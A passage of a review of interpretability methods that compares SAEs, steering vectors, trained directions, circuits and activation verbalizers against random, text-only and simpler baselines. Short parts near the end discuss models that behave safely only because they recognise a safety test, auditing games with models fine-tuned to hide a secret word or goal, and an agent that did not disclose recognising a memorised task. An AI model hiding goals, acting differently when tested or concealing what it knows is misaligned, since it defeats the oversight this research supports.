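A metric can separate trained models from random ones without separating learned dictionaries from random ones, and the reverse is also possible. A model with random weights contains no information about where Paris is, so causal editing would separate trained from random models even with a poor dictionary. Conversely, an SAE could learn precise single-token features that reconstruct activations much better than random directions do, but an SAE trained on a random network could learn the same kind of features.

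### The case for SAEs

Both groups present their results as a criticism of the scores, not as proof that SAEs fail. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, SAE researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks considered Heap and colleagues' results valid but partly explained by the automated-interpretability procedure.

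*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) supports the view that the metrics are weak. Chanin found that scores on two metrics, which measure the effects of removing selected features, get worse as an SAE trains when the test removes 500 features, so an untrained SAE would score better than a trained one. Sparse probing with one feature is more dependable, but repeated evaluations of the same SAE still varied enough that two single results need to differ by about 0.035 to be distinguishable. The gap between the Frozen Decoder and the trained SAE is only 0.03.

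The frozen baselines also contain more information than their names suggest. Korznikov and colleagues drew the Frozen Decoder's directions to match the covariance of real activations (how their values vary together). When the directions were instead drawn uniformly at random, explained variance fell from 0.570 to 0.430 and sparse probing from 0.692 to 0.669. The causal-editing test also includes a trained step that selects which features to swap, and this step is used for every SAE tested, including the frozen ones.

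The Soft-Frozen Decoder has considerable freedom to learn. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, which allows it to turn by up to about 37 degrees. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any given concept. Turning it 37 degrees toward the concept can raise this to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature has essentially no chance of lying within the allowed range of any random start, but this rules out only a close match. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, the sparse probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the causal editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. Under that limit, a direction could still reach a similarity of about 0.3 with a concept.

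Some tests do distinguish trained dictionaries from random alternatives. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Editing a few features gave much less control over the model's answer with a frozen decoder than with trained dictionaries. The survey also notes a large gap between trained and random chess-playing models, where researchers can check features against the position on the board.

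Random weights can also be a useful control for features found without an SAE. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reads features directly from small groups of numbers in an activation. In Qwen3.5-4B, the average score for separating tokens with a feature from those without it was 0.80 for the trained model and 0.61 for one copy with random weights. None of the 175 features tested reached the cut-off of 0.75 in that copy. In a random copy of Mistral-7B, 11 did, so some features can reach the cut-off even in a random network.

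Individual SAE features can be real even if average scores are uninformative. One way to look for real features is to train many SAEs from different random starts and see which features reappear. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs.

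A frozen decoder would almost never pass this test, because each run would start with different random directions. A Soft-Frozen decoder would also be unlikely to pass. If two directions each kept a similarity of 0.8 with unrelated random starts and both turned toward the same feature, their similarity to each other would be only about 0.36. Most features in these GPT-2 SAEs must therefore have moved well beyond the Soft-Frozen limit.

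The stable features, which returned in at least 95% of runs, also mattered more than the unstable ones, which returned in 5% or fewer. Removing the stable features harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, even though the larger number roughly made up for unstable features being active less often. The unstable features were also more superficial, with the word "substring" appearing in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for the stable features. However, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs occupied largely the same region of activation space, so they may divide up the same information in different ways rather than being just noise.

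All 96 SAEs were fitted to the same trained model, so their agreement shows that the features depend on the model's activations and not on the SAE's random initialisation. The model may not have had to learn anything to produce them, because a feature for a single common token could appear just as reliably in SAEs fitted to an untrained network. Repeating the experiment on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights would show how many of the stable features depend on training.

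## Steering and circuits compared with random alternatives

A feature that reappears in every SAE may still have no effect on the model's output. To test for an effect, researchers change the feature and see whether the output changes, but another intervention of the same size might have changed the output just as much.

Steering alters an activation that every later layer depends on, and those layers were not trained on large artificial changes. A large enough change in almost any direction can make a model less confident, more repetitive or more likely to agree.

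### Random directions

The usual control for a steering vector is a set of random vectors of the same length, which researchers add at the same layer and text positions on the same prompts. One random vector is too few, because some have much larger effects than others.

Suppose an honesty vector raises the rate of admitted errors by 25 percentage points. The researcher also tries 99 random vectors, which raise it by 10 points on average, so the honesty vector's net effect is 15 points. Three of the random vectors raise the rate by 25 points or more. With the formula that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses for random networks, the p-value is (1 + 3) / (99 + 1), or 0.04. Running more prompts would measure each vector's effect more precisely, but only more random vectors can lower the smallest possible p-value. If the researcher searched several layers and strengths for the honesty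 vector's best result, each random vector needs the same search.

Even if honesty plays no role, the honesty vector differs from a random vector. It is made from averaged activations, so it points in a direction in which real activations vary, and the model may respond more to such directions whatever they represent. The formula ignores this difference and treats the honesty vector as one more random draw. A stricter control is a vector made from the same texts with their labels shuffled before averaging, rescaled to the length of the honesty vector. Another is a vector for an unrelated concept. If the honesty vector has a larger effect than random directions but not than a vector for "bread", its effect is not specific to honesty.

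Some published effects are much larger than those of random vectors. For example, in Zou and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B could often locate an injected concept but did worse than chance when the injected vectors were random ones of the same size.

Random directions are a weaker control when researchers delete a direction instead of adding one. In an activation of 4,096 numbers, a random direction accounts for about 1/4,096 of the variation on average, so deleting it removes almost nothing. A fairer comparison would delete directions that account for as much variation as the direction being tested.

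### A trained direction can use an unused pathway

Researchers often train a direction to have the effect they are looking for. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, learns which part of an activation to copy from one prompt to another so that the output changes as intended. Random directions are not trained this way, so a trained direction that outperforms them may show only that the training worked.

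Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the danger with a tiny network that returns its input. From an input x, it computes three hidden numbers and then an output:

hidden numbers = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The third number carries the input, x, to the output. The first also equals x, but it doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

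The next example patches along a direction that combines the first two numbers equally, from a run with an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1. The hidden numbers for the input of 1 are originally (1, 0, 1). The two runs differ by 4 in the first number and 0 in the second, and the patch spreads this difference equally over both, giving (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the input. But the network never uses this route on its own, and replacing the first two numbers completely, with 5 and 0, would leave the output at 1.

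Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They used DAS to find two directions that carry information about which name came first, one inside the feed-forward block of layer 8 and one in the running total after that layer. An earlier analysis had not given that block a significant role in the task. Normally the logit for the right name is about 3.5 higher than for the wrong one. In the table, a reduction of 100% would close this gap, and a larger one would reverse it.

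| What the researchers patched | Reduction in the logit gap | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0% |
| Running total: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole running total | 123.6% | 54.8% |

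The feed-forward block computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768 before adding them to the running total, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the output. Removing the part of the learned direction that lies in these dimensions eliminates most of its effect, and patching the whole block slightly strengthens the right answer. These results come from held-out sentences with different names and templates, so overfitting to particular sentences does not explain them. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

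The direction in the running total passed the same checks. For this direction, "disconnected" means the part not read by three attention heads known to copy the name. About 91% of the direction's length lay in the part they do read, compared with 50% for a random direction. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive, versus about 0.03 for random directions.

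Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the feed-forward block might contain two directions that both carry the position of the names and normally cancel out, in which case patching one of them exposes a real signal. They consider it implausible that so many blocks would contain such perfectly balanced pairs. Tanyel and Ayvaz report in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) that Wu and colleagues have disputed Makelov and colleagues' interpretation.

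Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a more general account of why patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it. The effects of patching an activation's perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. On this account, the remainder of the running total in GPT-2 would have an opposing effect of about 17 points, the difference between 140.7% and 123.6%. A larger effect from a part than from the whole is therefore not proof of either an illusion or a cleaner representation.

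The training objective largely determines how large an effect a learned direction has. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the activation after the last layer, where replacing all of it has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt. This full replacement is a useful baseline because it involves no training. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction moved the model's judgement of a film review three times as far as the full replacement did, and across six small models the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. DAS normally rewards ever larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that training aimed to match the effect of replacing the prompt, the learned effect came close to that target in 14 models.

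### Circuits against random circuits

A circuit can also look better than it is when its score isn't compared with anything. The study that proposed a circuit for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small gave it a faithfulness score of 0.2, where 0 would mean the circuit matches the model exactly. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* that this score is hard to interpret on its own.

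Shi and colleagues treat a circuit as a set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks. To run the circuit alone, they replace the value passed along every other connection with either zero or the value from a similar prompt that lacks the key information. For example, the model should complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73, and the similar prompt has 1901 instead of 1973.

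They devised three strict tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit should do better than the full model on about half of the inputs. In the independence test, the scores of the model without the circuit should be unrelated to those of the full model. The minimality test checks for unnecessary connections by removing each one in turn and comparing the damage with that from removing a connection on a random path that the researchers added to the circuit.

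Two circuits that programmers built into networks by hand passed all three tests. The table gives the results for four circuits that researchers discovered in trained models. "Induction" means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and "docstring" means predicting the next variable name in a description of a Python function.

| Circuit | Inputs on which the circuit beats the model | p-value for independence | Minimality |
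|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 3% (fail) | 0.669 (pass) | Pass |
| Mary and John | 24% (fail) | 0.01 (fail) | Fail |
| Greater than | 7% (fail) | 0.000 (fail) | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% (fail) | 0.01 (fail) | Conflicting results |

Shi and colleagues describe the docstring circuit as minimal in their main text, but report in the appendix that fewer than half of its connections matter significantly more than random ones. They could also remove about half of the greater-than circuit and a fifth of the Mary-and-John circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

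A circuit passes each of these tests when the researchers find no significant problem, so a test with little data is easier to pass. The induction dataset has only 40 sequences, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss real failures. The Bonferroni correction also makes the minimality test easier to pass, because unnecessary connections become harder to detect.

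Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random circuits, built by adding random paths from input to output until each reached a chosen size. A circuit passed if it was more faithful than at least 96 of the 100, which is statistically significant evidence that it would beat a random circuit more than 90% of the time. The Mary-and-John and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections, while the induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits with 30%.

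Beating random circuits of the same small size would be much weaker evidence than beating random circuits with 90% of the connections, because a few random connections rarely carry the information the task needs. The larger random circuits should fail mainly when they miss something essential. If the proposed circuit contains exactly what the task needs, a random circuit should match it about as often as it includes the whole proposed circuit. The induction circuit came closer to this pattern than the docstring circuit.

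Removing a circuit tests whether the model needs it. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing an equally large random set of connections outside it. When the random sets could also include connections from the circuit, removing the docstring circuit no longer did clearly more damage than removing a random set. The results also depended on the replacement values. Oddly, with values from similar prompts, replacing everything in GPT-2 did less damage than replacing only the greater-than or Mary-and-John circuit, but this did not happen with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it.

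### Two circuits that explain the same output

A circuit can beat every random alternative and still not be the only good explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows this with a system whose one input, X, is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X. The output is 1 if A or B is 1, so it always equals X.

Suppose a researcher tests the circuit that contains only A by setting B to 0. The output still equals X, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. The circuit with only B and the circuit with both components are equally faithful. An empty circuit always outputs 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1. If X is 1 half the time, each single-component circuit is therefore 50 percentage points more accurate than this baseline. A researcher who prefers small circuits would reject the one with both components, even though it is the only complete description of the system, and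 would have no basis for choosing between the other two because A and B are interchangeable.

Researchers can resolve this by setting A or B directly and comparing the system's output with each circuit's prediction. A circuit that omits a component predicts that setting that component will not change the output.

| Test | System's output | Only A | Only B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
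| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Setting A to 1 when X is 0 rules out the circuit with only B, and setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A. Two interventions on A would also be enough, because setting A to 0 when X is 1 leaves the output at 1, whereas the circuit with only A predicts 0. A researcher who tried only this last intervention might conclude that A does nothing, although A can produce the output by itself.

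### Perfect scores on random networks

An interchange intervention gives a variable the value it would have had with a different input. Researchers use it to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. They choose the part of an activation that they think represents a variable in the algorithm, copy that part from one prompt to another, and check whether the network gives the answer the algorithm would give. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of answers that match the algorithm's. If the network and the algorithm respond alike to these interventions, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

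To find the variable, researchers first transform the activation, usually with a linear map that DAS learns. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently flexible map can match any algorithm that solves a task to any network that solves the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for any output, each layer has some activation that would produce it. It shows that a suitable map exists, but not that researchers could learn it from limited data.

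Sutter and colleagues learned such maps in experiments, even for networks that could not do the task. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the Mary-and-John task, using an algorithm with a variable for the order of the names. With a flexible map, models of every size reached 100% accuracy when their weights were random. The two smallest models scored lower after training than before it.

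Even a random network gives different prompts different activations, so a flexible map can compute the order of the names from those activations and then produce whatever activation makes the network give the required answer. Like a powerful probe that memorises random labels, the map itself performs the computation that researchers want to attribute to the network.

Simpler maps were more informative. In the largest model, a linear map reached near-perfect accuracy only after full training, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability to do the task. Even flexible maps did not fit every algorithm in practice. On a smaller task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, none of the maps scored much above 50% for an algorithm that copied the first input, although Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was not powerful enough.

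Restricting researchers to linear maps would not fully solve the problem. A linear map could miss a real mechanism, because some concepts may not be encoded linearly. The direction in GPT-2's feed-forward block was also linear, yet it worked through a pathway the model does not normally use.

### When interventions are better evidence than correlations

Despite these problems, interventions can answer questions that observation cannot. In the two-component system, X, A, B and the output always have the same value, so no probe could tell whether the output depends on A. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 shows that A can affect the output. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, a probe could read the input perfectly from the first hidden number, but replacing that number alone never changes the output. In reply to researchers who want to treat explanations as descriptive statistics, *The Dead Salmons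 of AI Interpretability* argues that many explanations claim a component carries out a certain step, and that testing such a claim requires an intervention.

An intervention gives stronger causal evidence only if a comparable intervention without the claimed property fails to produce the same result. Researchers should compare a steering vector with random vectors and vectors for other concepts. For a trained direction, they should also patch the whole activation, and separately test the direction without the part that cannot affect later layers. If they use a flexible map, they should fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights.

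None of these controls shows that a mechanism is the only one. Showing that would require intervening on the alternatives, which was easy with two known components. In a large network, a backup pathway may operate only on some prompts, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions would reveal it.

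## Tools that read internals compared with methods that see only text

A direction or circuit can beat every random alternative without helping researchers learn anything they couldn't learn from the model's input and output. For example, a tool that reads a model's activations may correctly detect that the user is angry, but researchers don't need the tool if the user's message is full of insults. To test whether a tool is useful, researchers compare it with a simpler method that has no access to activations, such as asking a language model to read the text.

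### When text is the right baseline

Suppose a study claims that a model represents anger as a direction in layer 20. Showing that another reader can detect anger equally well from the message alone does not count against this claim, because the model and the reader can both have the information. Comparisons with random networks and interventions on the direction are better tests of whether it exists and what it does.

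Now suppose the study claims that the direction helps auditors identify angry users. The auditors can already read the messages, so the tool's contribution is

score with the text and the tool − score with the text alone

Some studies instead compare the tool alone with the text alone, which is easier to run but less informative about what the tool adds. A tool that scores lower than a reader of the text may still detect cases the reader misses, while one that scores the same may detect no additional cases.

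### Answering questions without the activations

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared verbalizers with a model that saw only text. They call information privileged if researchers can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. The paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2026 as *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?*

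The study tested two methods. Patchscopes inserts one activation from the target model into a second model, which then completes a prompt about it. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the second model to answer questions about the target model's activations at all positions in a text. In the main tests, the two models were both versions of Llama-3.1-8B or both versions of Ministral-8B.

The questions came from datasets that earlier papers had used to show that verbalizers work. For example, the verbalizer received activations from a text about the United States and had to name the country's currency. The baseline model received the text and the question but no activations. The table shows the share of correct answers for Llama.

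| Question | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

For Ministral, the averages were 0.61 for LIT, 0.27 for Patchscopes and 0.68 for text only. Across both models, LIT was significantly better than the text-only baseline in three of 12 comparisons and significantly worse in another three. The verbalizers' scores are averages over layers 1 to 15, so a well-chosen layer might score higher. But Patchscopes produced one answer for each layer of the second model and got credit if any was right.

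The text-only model had roughly the same knowledge as the target model and tied with the verbalizers, so a high score on these datasets is not evidence of privileged information. The verbalizers may still have used the activations.

Li and colleagues trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from the activations it produced, then gave an ordinary Llama model only the reconstructed text and the question. The Llama model averaged 0.64, the same as the verbalizer LIT. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by recovering the text from the activations and answering from its own knowledge, although this experiment does not prove that verbalizers do this.

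### Whose knowledge a description contains

To separate what the two models knew, Li and colleagues invented people and trained only the target model on their biographies. In PersonaQA, the first version of this dataset, each person's country, favourite food and other attributes fit the associations of their name. LIT named the right country for 72% of the people, compared with 36% for the text-only baseline, so access to the activations appeared to help considerably.

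The second version shuffled the attributes, so names no longer hinted at them. LIT's score for countries fell to 3%. When LIT read activations from a target trained on the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, so it was apparently guessing from the names. The third version used made-up people and attributes. Both verbalizers scored zero on every question, even though the target model had learned the facts.

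Li and colleagues then also trained the verbalizer on a larger set of made-up people. LIT's average accuracy over six attributes was 24% when the target had learned about these people and 27% when the target was a Llama model that had never encountered them. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing explains part of both scores. But if the verbalizer were reading the target's knowledge, accuracy should have been higher for the target that had learned about these people.

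These results don't show that all the information was available to the verbalizer. A linear probe on the target's activations did only about as well as LIT, so the facts may be hard to extract by any method. The experiments also cover only models with about 8 billion parameters and two fairly early verbalizers. A verbalizer from a different model family would separate the sources of knowledge more cleanly, but Ministral scored between 0 and 0.20 on the original datasets when it read Llama's activations with LIT.

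### Predicting what a prompt edit will do

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested newer tools in *Would this change your answer?*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme. They gave every predictor the text and let some also use a tool, which directly measures how much the tool adds.

Claude Opus 4.6 first looked for unexpected behaviour in a target model's responses, mostly to real user prompts, and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". When Claude renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the error.

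The predictor receives the original conversation, the behaviour and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the correct answers clear, the researchers used only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by at most 15. The ineffective edits were also plausible, because the investigator had considered them worth testing.

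Predictors with a tool could make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or an SAE with descriptions of its features. The calls were read-only, because a predictor that could change the prompt or the activations could approximate the experiment instead of predicting its result. The table gives AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5, on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

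| Predictor | Text only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions significantly worse. The tools also did not help Opus predict the behaviour of a second target, Qwen3-8B. The researchers did not test the other two predictors on that target.

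Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of calls and the number of text positions per call for Opus. AUROC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. They also had another Claude model spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but this wide search found no improvement. It is still unknown how far above 0.81 any predictor could get without running the experiment.

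### Why helpful readings did not raise the score

The tools did change the predictors' answers. In an earlier run, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The proposed edit added a reminder that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions contained nothing about which models can generate text, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimated probability that the reminder would help from 0.50 to 0.25.

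In another case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one. The predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference, and its estimate fell from 0.56 to 0.32.

The NLA made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not. Given the mix of edits in the dataset, overall accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points.

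Karvonen and colleagues also found that only 3 of 479 claims about effective edits had an NLA description stating that the edited feature caused the behaviour. Descriptions with weaker supporting clues appeared for 47% of effective edits and 30% of ineffective ones. These clues alone predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.60, but adding them to the text-only prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001, because the text already supplied almost all the same information.

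Supporters of these tools often argue that they are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers can then test by other means. The original NLA study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues included four such cases. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian, apparently because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause and asked for five hypotheses. For every case and both models, the published cause was among the first three hypotheses in at least 60% of samples. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess.

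A model might also have information about itself that no outside reader has. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how prompt edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. After training on the same examples, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Belinda Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models in a narrower task, predicting whether removing a hint would change an answer. The result may therefore depend on the task or the amount of training.

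### SAE probes against ordinary probes

To test whether an elaborate tool is worth using, researchers can compare it with a simpler method that also reads activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with ordinary probes on 113 classification datasets, mainly using Gemma-2-9B. They imagined a researcher who uses validation data to pick the best of five ordinary probing methods for each dataset, then added SAE probes to the options. The researcher would have picked an SAE probe for 14 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average score on new test data.

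The researchers expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, because their features are supposed to match meaningful concepts. But SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. They also did worse on average than logistic regression, a standard linear probe, when some training labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but did not respond to the French translation.

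The strength of the baseline affected the results. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes use every token, the share rose to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could use every token too. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from using more of the text.

SAE features also seemed useful for finding faults in datasets. One feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, including some that a well-known dataset labels as grammatical. Logistic regression flagged such sentences too. The SAE feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, which is an advantage for finding faults. But the two methods were about equally accurate overall, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

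### Steering against prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether methods that use activations can detect a concept in a text and make a model include a concept in its answers (steering). It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma-2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines how well the answer includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. A low score on any of the three lowers the overall score.

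| Method | Reads or edits activations | Steering score | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Classifier on word counts | No | not tested | 0.914 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | Yes | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | Yes | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | Yes | 0.165 | 0.695 |
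| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | Yes | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Prompting was the best way to steer, though its advantage over ReFT-r1 was small in the smaller model and large in the bigger one. Wu and colleagues also cite studies, including work by Bhalla and colleagues, which found that stronger steering with SAEs and several other methods weakens the model's other abilities.

Three methods that read activations detected concepts slightly better than prompting did. Their lead was only about 0.01, and prompting scored highest at the later layer of the larger model. The three methods also learned from labelled examples, while the prompting baseline only asked a language model to rate the text. A word-count classifier that learned from the examples scored 0.914, so much of the task required no understanding of the concept.

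Choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so poor descriptions explain much of the SAEs' weak detection score. Choosing features this way did not improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, obtained much better steering by matching features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts and choosing a separate strength for each feature. Their SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights and averaged 0.615 in AxBench, but still did not match prompting. They kept only well-matched features that also passed a check of how strongly they affect the output, so the result may not apply to a concept chosen in advance.

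Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline for steering, because developers train the models to follow instructions. The comparison is fair if the claim is that steering is a good way to control a model, since anyone who can steer a model can also prompt it. If the claim is only that a feature causally affects the output, it is irrelevant that prompting works better than steering.

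### Agents that may already know the answer

Researchers have begun to use AI agents to run interpretability experiments, and often judge them by whether they reproduce published findings, which an agent might do from memory. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six known circuits and asked it to work out what each component does. Its explanations often, but not consistently, matched those of human experts. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments did about as well.

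The researchers then asked Claude about the circuits without giving it any experimental results. Claude listed individual attention heads and their published roles for the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 Small. It guessed an algorithm similar to the published one for another circuit, which tracks the contents of boxes. Claude had not mentioned that it recognised the Mary-and-John task during the original analysis.

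To test how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results for the Mary-and-John circuit with scrambled versions. Accuracy barely changed until scrambled values made up more than 70% of the mixture, then dropped substantially. Fully scrambled results contain almost no information about the circuit, so the agent's accuracy on them is a baseline for memory and guessing. The agent did better with real results, which means memory alone does not explain its performance. Moderate scrambling may have had little effect either because the agent filled the gaps from memory or because the pattern was still visible through the noise.

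Published explanations are also an imperfect standard for grading an agent's answers. One attention head in a small Pythia model was described in published work as attending to the previous token, but in 150 other texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that disagrees with the published role may therefore be right.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. They swap the weights of two attention heads and measure how much the model's output changes, assuming that heads with the same function are interchangeable. Higher scores are better. Random groupings of the Mary-and-John heads averaged −0.28, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and the published grouping scored 0.21. An agent that had memorised the published grouping would also do well, so the test still needs a comparison with an agent that has seen no experimental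 results.

### Where the text itself misleads

A tool that reads internals may perform no better than a method that sees only text, but that result may not hold when the text doesn't reveal what matters. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the Anthropic study, one of the researchers gives two examples. A model might refrain from harming someone because it recognises a safety test, without writing that down. It might also give an answer that it internally represents as flawed, but whose flaw is too subtle for people to notice. Editing the prompt would not easily settle either case, since researchers may be unable to build a convincing scenario in which a model could do serious harm.

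In the Anthropic study, by contrast, every correct answer came from editing a prompt, so the cause was always in the visible text. This favours predictors that read the text. The same researcher still thought the tools could plausibly have helped, and became less confident in their reliability when they did not help.

Activation-based tools have helped in auditing games, where researchers fine-tune a model to have a secret or a hidden goal and an auditor tries to uncover it. Karvonen and colleagues cite several studies in which the kinds of tools they tested gave clear improvements. In one game, the model knows a secret word that it must not reveal. The word does not appear in the text, so someone who sees only the text has little evidence of what it is. A successful strategy was to find which concepts are active just as the model's reply begins and pick out any that appear nowhere in the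 conversation.

This success may not extend to hidden behaviour that arises in ordinary training. Narrow fine-tuning tends to leave a conspicuous trace in the activations, and the results can vary considerably with how researchers trained the model. Nothing unusual stood out in the behaviours Karvonen and colleagues studied, because an ordinary feature of the prompt caused them.

Anthropic also uses these tools in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, where readings often cannot be checked independently. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues point out that such readings often imply a causal claim. For example, a reading that a model considered a permissions bypass legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have done it otherwise. They also acknowledge that most case studies in system cards include no comparison with someone who read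 only the transcript. Adding one would show which conclusions depend on the tool, though not whether a reading is true.

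## Choosing a matched baseline, with prompt edits as the example

A good baseline shares everything with the test condition except the factor the claim is about. Researchers can check this more easily for prompts, where the edit and the control are both ordinary text, than for activations, where an edit changes thousands of numbers at once. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) edited prompts to test whether language models respond to details such as a patient's gender. They measured only the models' outputs, but their way of matching a baseline also works for activations.

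### Swapping a patient's gender

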